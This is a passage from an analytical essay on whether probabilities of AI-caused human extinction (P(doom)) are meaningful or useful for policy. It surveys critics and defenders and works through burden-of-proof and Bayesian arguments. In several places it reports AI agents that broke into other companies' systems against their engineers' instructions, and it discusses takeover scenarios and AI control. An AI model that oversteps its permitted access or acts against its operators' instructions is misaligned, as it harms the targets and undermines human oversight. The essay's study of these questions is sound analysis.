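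They don't object to forecasting extinction as academic research, and think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They are content for forecasters to keep publishing but ask them to explain how they reached their numbers, and praise the XPT for doing so. They are harsher about surveys that average many AI researchers' probability estimates, and think policymakers should ignore these surveys.

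Narayanan and Kapoor are also willing to use forecasts of AI's progress. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they accepted this at face value, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they regard as a poor guide to what AI can do at work. A forecast about a better measure of general ability could have changed their minds about policy without anyone giving a probability of extinction.

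Finally, they oppose restrictions on AI development, but they favour government measures that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

### How the argument has developed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They write that they have "not tried to quantify probabilities", and they make reducing the uncertainty a main goal of policy. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay also keeps the earlier objection, contrasting probabilities of AI risk with the actuarial data that insurers use to set prices.

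A guide to the essay, published in AI as Normal Technology that September, gives another reason to distrust long-range forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to describe the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record isn't much evidence. If the pattern is general, it matters for extinction risk, which depends on how people and institutions respond as well as on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure what AI agents can do now, and are turning their own testing project into an early warning system.

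Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their minds about some of the dangers. The 2025 guide said that keeping AI under control without perfecting its aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, after the break-ins, they wrote that control was not a solved problem. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now want urgent action to prevent such incidents, including making companies liable for what their agents do. This is consistent with the 2024 essay, because the case for such action rests on events that have already happened and doesn't require a probability of extinction.

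### Stronger and weaker objections

Several writers objected to Hubinger's 10% in the autumn of 2026, and Shendruk went the furthest. Shendruk's article calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and one of its headings is "A meaningless prediction". It quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who think better evidence could in theory justify the estimates. But Shendruk says a better method wouldn't help because there is nothing to put into the equations, and that averaging the experts' baseless answers would only produce another baseless number.

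These objections all concern a lack of evidence, which makes a probability unjustified but not meaningless. Readers who see that Hubinger puts the risk above 10% and LeCun puts it below 0.01% learn that the two disagree and roughly by how much, which they couldn't learn if the numbers were meaningless.

Shendruk also says that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. This comparison puts warnings about AI in a reference class, right after the article's claim that AI extinction has no baseline. Nobody could survive to record a correct prediction in that class. A separate complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as the more than 1,600 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. That may be true, but a well-supported estimate of 10% would be at least as distracting,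 so the distraction is not evidence against the number.

Gold's complaint is more limited. He accepts that such credences are useful for comparing and revising beliefs, but objects that the public will mistake them for expert estimates. He adds that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. This argument about experience is the weaker part of his case. Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives a similar figure, and if no field has a record of predicting AI extinction, as Gold says, more years in one wouldn't have helped.

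Cantrill thinks the harm lies in the fear. When he was a first-year student, he and some friends ran into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work in the week before final exams, and some refused to believe the students when they admitted it was a prank. He concludes that experts can't easily take fear back once they have spread it, so they should be most careful when raising an alarm. The comparison is unfair to Hubinger and Coxon in one respect, because the students knew there was no virus.

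But Cantrill also argues that the danger is exaggerated. He builds computers, and says that engineering requires action in the physical world, that robots can't yet do this work, and that AI has only as much control over physical systems as people give it. These are reasons to think extinction within ten years is unlikely. If robots started building factories by themselves, that would weaken this argument but not the complaint about spreading fear. Cantrill also invokes the astronomer Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and puts the burden of proof on those making the claim. Applying the rule already requires a judgment about probability, since a claim is extraordinary only if it was very unlikely to begin with.

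The economist Harford (2026) makes the mildest objection in *The problem with P(doom)*. He thinks people should discuss how to stop AI from killing everyone, but doubts that exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, a method that doesn't work for extinction.

Harford argues, more unusually, that even an accurate forecast can be useless. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have missed the arrival of laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of AI extinction was exactly 4% still wouldn't know whether to guard power stations, laboratories or the AI companies'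 own computers. A reliable method of estimating the risk would therefore resolve most of Shendruk's and Gold's complaints, but not Harford's objection.

### What forecasts can still do for policy

Forecasters reply that officials who avoid numbers will instead use words such as "unlikely" and "negligible", which are worse. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to such phrases, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, a figure that they and many experts thought far too high for an optimist. But the misunderstanding was noticeable because she gave a number. If she had only called the risk small, listeners would probably have agreed with her without realizing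 that they meant something else.

Numbers also make it possible to catch contradictions. Suppose a sceptic gives AI extinction a probability of one in a million, and a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off electricity across the United States for a day. The sceptic says that after such an attack they would put the risk of extinction at 1%. The rules of probability require that

P(extinction) ≥ P(attack) × P(extinction | attack)

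The right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the sceptic must either multiply today's estimate by at least 100 or admit that the attack would worry them less than they said. But the check can't show which estimate is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor want a justification that would persuade someone who starts from different beliefs.

Forecasting has worked for some events without close precedents. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This example supports putting numbers on political risks, but the essay already accepts such forecasts. Russia had attacked Ukraine before, and the forecasters learned within three months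 whether they were right.

The defenders' best argument depends less on the extinction figure itself. They say that a policymaker gains most from working out which events would come before a catastrophe, forecasting them, and deciding in advance how to respond. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters predict losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can check the predictions of smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about larger ones. Extrapolating from small disasters to the death of everyone is risky, as titotal's figures for terrorism showed. But a government could benefit from a good forecast of AI-assisted attacks on power stations without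 extrapolating, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that use.

A reader of the essay raised a difficulty for both sides in the comments on AI as Normal Technology. A government deciding on a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, then estimate how much a plan to deflect one would help. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and companies already work on controlling their products because customers want AI that follows instructions. So it is unclear how much safety work forecasters assume when they give a P(doom). If a forecaster gives 2% because they expect governments to intervene, an official who treats that estimate as a reason not to intervene has misunderstood it and may help make it wrong. Forecasters could avoid this by giving separate probabilities with and without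 the policy, but both would still need the kind of justification the essay demands.

### Whether low estimates are any better

If nobody can justify a 10% estimate of the risk of AI extinction, nobody can justify one in a million either, because no reference class reliably gives a low figure and no theory implies one. The essay sometimes reads as though only high estimates were doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

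Commenters on AI as Normal Technology asked how anyone could know that restrictions would backfire if the risk was so hard to estimate. It is possible to know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Most people couldn't give the probability of a fire, but they know that smoking in bed makes one more likely because they understand how fires start. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a comparable understanding of how AI might kill everyone, and they have argued that nobody has a theory good enough for estimating the risk. They may have good reasons for expecting restrictions to backfire, but those reasons should face the same scrutiny as the case for restrictions.

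Another commenter imagined a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have data on how dangerous the aliens were, but people would still expect the government to keep them away from the population until it knew more. A defender of the essay can answer that the spaceship has already landed, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Even so, the example shows that lacking a probability is no reason to carry on as usual.

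### Who has to prove their case

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote why they examine only the ways forecasters might exaggerate. People use high estimates to argue for restricting others' freedom, so those people must justify their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

They are proposing a rule that the government shouldn't restrict people when nobody can justify an estimate. They aren't claiming that low estimates are more accurate, just as a criminal court that acquits a defendant for lack of evidence isn't declaring the defendant innocent.

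A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), makes the rule more flexible. Replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, it accepts that precaution is sometimes right but says that extraordinary measures need a stronger justification. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. By these tests, an emergency decree against all open models would need a very strong case, while a law requiring AI companies to secure their test systems would need much less.

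The comparison with a criminal court fails in an important way. A wrongful acquittal may harm others, but the court has good reason to worry most about the defendant, who could lose their liberty. If the high estimates of AI risk are right, leaving the companies alone exposes eight billion people to a risk of death, and hardly any of them agreed to it. Coxon made this complaint when he accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Any of those people could turn the principle around and ask why they should face this danger because of somebody else's disputed belief that it is negligible.

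Governments routinely stop people from endangering others, and they sometimes put the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it; the regulator doesn't have to show that it is poisonous. So the fact that a government uses force when it bans something, but not when it permits it, isn't enough to settle who should bear the burden of proof.

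A better answer is that everyone imposes some risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Each driver slightly endangers every pedestrian they pass. If a merely imaginable danger were enough to shift the burden of proof, anyone could halt any activity by thinking of a disaster, as some people tried to do with the Large Hadron Collider. Drug regulators can demand proof of safety because many medicines have turned out to be harmful. Someone who wants AI companies to carry the burden of proof should likewise have to show that the danger is real, though not its exact size.

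The evidence for extinction risk is still mostly argument, but there are now recorded cases of loss of control involving the companies that train the most capable models. The 2024 essay's rule therefore still protects a small firm that runs an open model, but gives much less protection to a developer whose own agents have broken into other companies' systems. Restrictions on such a developer lack one of the three marks of an extraordinary measure, because the developer is directly responsible for the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan now support liability and organisational standards for these companies, which puts part of the burden on them.

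The principle is particularly awkward for Anthropic. It protects people from laws based on beliefs they could reasonably reject, but Hubinger, who heads the company's alignment research, holds the belief in question and puts the probability of the danger above 10%. He spoke only for himself, and colleagues may disagree with him, but his estimate makes it hard for the company to dismiss the danger as too speculative to justify restrictions.

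Those who want restrictions often add that a government can lift a mistaken restriction, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. That is a strong reason for caution, but delay can also do permanent harm. If restricting advanced AI delays a cure for a common cancer by five years, lifting the restriction later won't bring back the people who died of that cancer in the meantime.

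## The claim that the scenario is science fiction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers forecasting AI extinction, as long as nobody bases laws on the forecasts. Other critics object to putting any probability on extinction because they consider the scenario a fantasy.

### What the critics say

In the September 2026 essay, Marcus concedes to Coxon that people at OpenAI and Anthropic really do fear their own products, and he presumes that someone will eventually build a superintelligence. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. Even if they were, and nobody could unplug them, he thinks someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person.

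The best attempt Marcus knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls it entertaining science fiction and finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

In July 2025, Marcus also gave a number, putting his P(doom) at "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. Two months earlier he had thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He changed his mind after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 and couldn't stop the model from praising Hitler, while Musk was hoping to build billions of robots.

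The same essay says that we are "still, perhaps, hopefully, in the realm of science fiction". By this, Marcus seems to mean that the danger hasn't arrived yet. The headline of his 2026 essay denies only that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing with Coxon "around timing", which suggests that he thinks the danger is possible.

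In the October essay, Ball writes that the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not the probabilities. He thinks AI companies have set the terms of the debate by exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and by presenting their staff as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. When CNN asked Coxon how AI would kill everyone, Coxon pointed to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it?"

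Ball still wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. The psychologist Steven Pinker also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject both the predictions of doom and the industry's promises. The podcast notes for *AGI* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) call *AI 2027* "an elaborate science fiction scenario". *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes a subculture in the industry that believes it is building a "machine god". It quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls doomers and boosters two sides of the same coin because both assume that AI will inevitably become autonomous and powerful.

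These critics could be saying that the scenario comes from fiction or advertising, that software can't have goals, or that nobody has described a mechanism worth considering. Each claim needs a different answer.

### Where the story comes from

The idea of a thinking machine is older than the computer. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", and argues that researchers who talk about thinking machines take advantage of their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, traces the fear of our own inventions back to *Frankenstein* and the myth of Prometheus. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), offers a commercial explanation instead. He thinks insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely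 important and deserves huge investment.

None of this shows that the prediction is false, because a novelist having thought of something is very little evidence about whether it will happen. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, 31 years before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima, but he also described a time machine, which no one has built.

But the origin of a story can explain why people believe it. If films would have made a robot uprising seem plausible even if AI were harmless, then many people finding it plausible isn't evidence of danger. Similarly, if AI companies would have issued the same warnings whether or not they were true, listeners should ignore the warnings and keep whatever probability they assigned before, which might be high or low.

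The warnings are probably not all advertising. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and notes that Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, Bender and Hanna grant that some signers of public warnings are genuinely concerned, though they think others are running a con. Commercial motives can also lead people to play down a danger. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its commercial interests should discount his reassurances too.

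Ball's point about framing is stronger as a point about responsibility. He objects to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" because they draw attention away from the company that ran the test. The complaint is fair, but it is compatible with any probability of extinction. The owner of a factory that might explode is responsible for the danger whether the chance is 10% or one in a million.

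### Whether software can have aims

Andreessen makes the boldest claim, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He says AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argues that it has no goals because it isn't alive and didn't evolve by struggling to survive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the category mistake famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, but it is the way these places are organised, so more searching wouldn't find it. If "AI wants to kill us" were this kind of mistake, nobody would need evidence to reject it. But Andreessen also asks the other side for a testable hypothesis,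 which makes sense only if their claim is meaningful and might be true.

Ryle's views fit poorly with Andreessen's argument. Ryle argued that wanting something is largely a matter of how one is disposed to behave, not a hidden event in the mind. By that standard, a program that kept finding new ways to reach the same result when blocked would have an aim, whatever it was made of.

Anyone who says that AI can't have aims needs to say which ability it lacks. If they mean that it has no feelings, they may be right, but a heat-seeking missile has no feelings either and can still hit an aircraft. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a system could do catastrophic harm without any hostility, for instance because its developers specified its objective badly. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that it also promises every child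 an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. If software can be compassionate without being alive, it can presumably have aims too.

A critic might mean instead that software can't choose its own steps towards a result, or can't act against its makers' wishes. That was easier to believe in 2023. According to Ball, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so against the engineers' instructions. He also reports a more reassuring interpretation from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, had accidentally left a route to the internet, and could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. That is a good reason not to say that the AI had escaped human control, but the agents still chose to use the route.

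A critic can still say that AI can't yet carry out a long plan against determined opposition, or do much in the physical world without human help. These claims are about present systems and could stop being true. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of *The AI Con* (2025), says the book's picture of AI's abilities would have been accurate in 2020. Such limits are a reason to think the probability of extinction is low, but they don't show that extinction is impossible.

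Bender, like Benthall, objects to the term "AI" because people use it for programs that play chess, predict protein shapes and match photos of faces. Speakers can avoid this ambiguity by saying which kind of system they mean. People can discuss whether nerve gas could kill everyone in a city, even though the word "chemicals" covers both nerve gas and table salt.

### Mere possibilities

Marcus's demand for an explanation applies even if extinction is possible. A critic can accept that AI might kill everyone and still say that nobody has described how in enough detail for governments or anyone else to take it into account.

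The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied a similar dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. Some critics feared that self-replicating nanosystems might eventually replace the human race, though nobody knew whether such things were feasible. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning of this form:

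- A can lead to B.
- B would be bad.
- So nobody should do A.

Such an argument is sometimes good enough. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to their head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe it is, but the visitor should still put it down.

People can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost anything a person does could start a conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson would therefore ignore possibilities that apply equally to every option and consider only those specific to the choice at hand. He proposes two tests.

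One response to a speculative scenario is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. Implants that could control people's behaviour might also let disabled people move again. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. If nobody could say anything more about either possibility, they would cancel out.

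The other test is whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Hansson's example is the fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor, which applies to almost any useful invention. A new kind of battery might lead to human extinction, but only through a series of accidents that any other product could have started. The argument about superintelligence does better because it relies on the ability to anticipate and defeat people's attempts to stop it, which batteries lack. Hansson also lists signs that an uncertain danger is serious, including novelty and effects without limits in space or time, and AI extinction has both.

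So the danger is specific enough to deserve attention, but the possibility that AI could save everyone still needs an answer. Showing that one outcome is more plausible than the other requires some explanation of how it would happen, which is a good reason for Marcus's demand. Optimists have to meet it too, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who according to Ball has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

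A critic can use Hansson's tests without having a probability in mind. Hansson says in a note that an opposite effect counts even if we can't tell which of the two effects is more plausible, because he doesn't want to bring probabilities in "through the backdoor".

The pistol analogy is less helpful to people who fear AI than it first seems. Everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, so the only question is whether this one is loaded. Putting it down also means giving up nothing, whereas giving up advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines.

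### Losing to a stronger opponent

When asked how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, people who expect this to happen often answer with an analogy from chess. An amateur who plays the world champion can be almost certain of losing without knowing any of the champion's moves in advance. Anyone who could predict all the moves would be as good as the champion, so it is unreasonable to expect people to describe in detail the plan of something much cleverer than they are.

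The critic can reply that the amateur knows a great deal. Both players have the same pieces and follow the same rules, and the stronger player has won countless recorded games. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a conflict with a superintelligence. Cleverness also matters less in some contests than in others. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against the best computer, and a chess champion who started with only a king and pawns would lose to a decent club player. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that what an AI can accomplish depends on its resources, authority and access to other systems as well as its intelligence.

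Winning is also different from killing everyone. A chess game can end in checkmate with most of the pieces still on the board. Spain conquered the Aztec Empire in 1521, and although disease and violence killed a huge number of Aztecs, more than a million Mexicans still speak their language, Nahuatl. The chess analogy is therefore much better support for predicting that people would lose control than for predicting that they would all die. A pessimist can answer that an AI that had won permanently would have plenty of time, and might destroy the last survivors by using their land for something else. That could be right, but the analogy is not evidence about what an AI would do after winning.

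Critics sometimes make a demand that nobody could meet. They say that people who fear extinction have no mechanism if they don't describe a scenario, but when Yudkowsky and Soares described one, Marcus called it science fiction. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as described, so any complete account of human extinction is bound to seem contrived.

It is better to divide the scenario into questions that researchers can study separately. Sienicki and Sienicki ask what could start a failure, what would spread it, which safeguards it would have to get past, what would happen to the survivors, and why they could never recover. They cite research on accidents and infrastructure that shows how local failures can spread, but say it doesn't establish that a failure involving AI would cause extinction. It is unfair to call the early steps "science fiction", because some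 have already happened on a small scale, but the label is much fairer for the last steps, for which there is hardly any evidence.

### Zero and one in a million

Suppose two critics hear the same evidence. One began by giving AI extinction a probability of one in a million, and the other gave it zero. Three independent pieces of evidence then arrive, each 100 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each piece multiplies the odds by 100:

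(1 / 999,999) × 100 × 100 × 100 ≈ 1

The first critic's probability rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000, then to about 1%, and then to about 50% (odds of 1). The second critic's probability would stay at zero even if a superintelligence had announced its plan and begun to carry it out.

The evidence has to be independent, so three newspaper reports of the same break-in wouldn't be enough. But the example shows how quickly someone who assigns a tiny probability should change their mind if the evidence is strong. Marcus went from "vanishingly unlikely" to 3% in about two months, which he couldn't have done by Bayes' rule if he had started at zero.

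Someone who rejects the question may deny having a prior of zero. Giving zero to "AI will kill everyone" means giving 100% to "AI will not kill everyone", and someone who thinks the first sentence is confused will think the second is too. Similarly, when Ryle's visitor learns that the university isn't a building, they shouldn't conclude that it is a building in another town. So lists of P(doom) estimates that give Andreessen's as 0% may misstate his view.

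A critic who only thinks the scenario is too vague to consider can also deny having given it a tiny probability, because they haven't given it one at all. Doctors in 1980 had assigned no probability to HIV, not even zero, because they had never thought of it. After several young men in Los Angeles fell ill with a rare pneumonia, doctors added a new disease to the list of possible explanations. Bayes' rule shows how to revise the probabilities of explanations already on the list, but not when to add a new one.

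The comparison isn't perfect, because everyone in this debate has already thought of AI extinction, so the critic leaves it off the list deliberately. That is reasonable if the critic can say what would justify adding it, such as an AI that kept running for weeks while its developers tried to shut it down. A critic who can't think of anything that would justify it will respond to new evidence the same way as someone with a prior of zero.

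## Whether a person who refuses a number has one anyway

Critics who don't include AI extinction among the possibilities they consider deny having a probability for it. Some of the people who fear it most won't give one either, so a refusal alone doesn't show that someone thinks the risk is small.

### Alarmed people who dislike P(doom)

Few people are as pessimistic about AI as Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But in a thread on X that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes in full, he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading "insane made-up" AGI arrival dates at parties, only for them to start trading P(doom) instead. He says that people treat their P(doom) as a kind of astrological sign. He objects that the number leaves out what people might do about the danger, and that two people with the same number can have completely different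 ideas of what will happen. Most people have never practised the kind of forecasting that would let them express such a belief meaningfully. He also thinks that forcing an intuition into numbers may damage it, so he doesn't put numbers on his own.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. That could be more informative, since someone who answers "better security at AI companies" expects a different danger from someone who answers "a worldwide ban". But commenters couldn't agree on what the question meant. One pointed out that extinction would still be possible under any policy, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted its probability reduced to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

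The same post mentions Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who refused to give an interviewer a P(doom) because he was "not particularly confident" in his answer. That wording implies that he had an answer.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objects mainly to the term's ambiguity. King doesn't object to probabilities as such, and suggests getting people used to them on harmless subjects, for example by saying there's a 60% chance of going to tonight's party. Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that people should use probability as a tool for discussing ideas and worry less about whether somebody else has the right number, which is partly why he detests the P(doom) meme.

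An alarmed writer on LessWrong also complained in 2026 that a bare probability sounds fatalistic. If a man tells his wife there's an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may doubt his commitment, which may raise the chance. The same writer can't think of any concrete way for superintelligence to turn out well, which suggests a P(doom) of 100%, but gives a much lower figure after allowing for ignorance.

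Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, replied that the question still separates people who disagree about something important. More than a third of his guests either argue about the nature of probability or give a figure below 10% or above 90%. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much easier to follow once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, whose writer puts the risk at around 80%, also recommends the question for starting a conversation. An engineer at an AI company who answers "under 1%" probably needs to discuss whether AI is dangerous at all, while one who answers "80%" can go straight to discussing what engineers should do about it.

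These writers mostly object to how people exchange the numbers. Each of their complaints could hold even if a person has some degree of belief that AI will cause human extinction, and several of these writers have published their own.

### Hinton's wild guess

Hinton gives a number but doesn't stand behind it. In *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a transcript from March 2023, a CBS interviewer asks him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He replies that it is somewhere between 0 and 100%, laughs, and adds that it's "not inconceivable". Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* describes a later interview in which he said the probability of AI taking over was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. He then narrowed this to between 10% and 20%, which he called a "wild guess", as he did on CNN.

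Hinton was no more confident in September 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he told *Newsnight* nobody knew how to estimate the probability, but that it would be silly to say it was only 1%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then complained that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that Hinton answered that he was pointing out a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

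A person can guess wildly and still rule out some answers. Someone in a football stadium may have no idea how many people are there but be sure there are more than a hundred, because they can see the crowd. Hinton needs a comparable reason for ruling out 1%, and ignorance isn't one, as titotal's example of the Yellowstone volcano showed. His reasons are that AI may soon be cleverer than people and that nobody has controlled anything like it before. Those are reasons to worry, but it's hard to say why they support 10% better than 1%.

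It isn't clear which number is Hinton's. In 2024 he said that he thought the risk was above 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He got the 10% to 20% figure by taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. The first figure describes how the danger looks to him, and the second describes what he thinks a reasonable person should believe given that experts disagree. If Hinton had refused to answer, a listener who insisted that he "really" had a number would have had to decide which of these it was.

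### Belief as betting

The idea that everyone has a number goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926) to measure beliefs by what people are prepared to do because of them. Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they thought that unlikely enough. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar account in *Foresight* (1937), in which your credence in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens.

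These prices must be consistent with each other. Suppose a man will pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if an AI-assisted attack cuts off electricity across the United States by 2030, and 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if no such attack happens. A bookmaker can sell him both for £1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so he loses 10p whatever happens. He can avoid this only if his two prices add up to no more than £1. If he must also sell at the same prices, they have to add up to exactly £1, because otherwise the bookmaker could buy both tickets from him for less than the £1 they will pay out. Similar arguments give the other basic rules of probability.

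But the argument first requires him to name a single price for each ticket. A bureau de change, by contrast, buys euros at one price and sells them at a higher one, and it can't lose money merely because the prices differ. A cautious person might buy the first ticket for 5p or less, sell it for 40p or more, and refuse to trade in between. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this person. So the betting argument shows that anyone who has such numbers should make them consistent, but not that everyone has them. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory on separate buying and selling prices in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

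Bets on extinction reveal even less about a person's probability. A ticket that pays £1 if AI kills everyone is worthless, since nobody would be left to collect. A person who was certain of extinction would pay no more for it than a person who thought it impossible.

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist is paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. On the simplest reading, Yudkowsky gains if he puts the chance of doom above 50%. But the bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone short of money might accept those terms without believing in doom.

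Comparisons avoid the problem of paying out a bet on extinction. Anyone can ask a person whether AI extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten, a thousand or a million. Someone who says "less likely" for the bag of ten and "more likely" for the bag of a million has placed the risk between one in a million and one in ten, even if they began by refusing to give a number. Followers of Ramsey expect that enough of these questions would narrow the range almost to a single number. The person refusing can reply that they would eventually have no opinion and would be inventing answers to satisfy the questioner. Nobody can settle this by argument alone, and the answer may differ from person to person.

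Alexander's *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues on more practical grounds that percentages are a convenient way to say how likely something seems, and work better than phrases such as "slightly unlikely". He also denies that a probability is supposed to show how much the person giving it knows. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads. If somebody has bent the coin to favour one side, but you have no idea which, 50% is still the best answer for the next toss.

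This is a good reply to people who think that one-off events can't have probabilities. It works less well for AI extinction, because a coin has two sides and we have no reason to favour either. Treating "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone" as equally likely would give extinction a 50% chance, while treating "everyone dies", "most people die" and "hardly anyone dies" as equally likely would give it 33%. Alexander doesn't recommend either calculation. But without a symmetry like the coin's, a person has to get the number from evidence or judgement, and the refuser objects that neither comes close to supporting a single figure.

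### Uncertainty without numbers

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they can't. A champagne producer knows roughly what proportion of bottles will burst, though not which ones, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no large group of similar cases to count.

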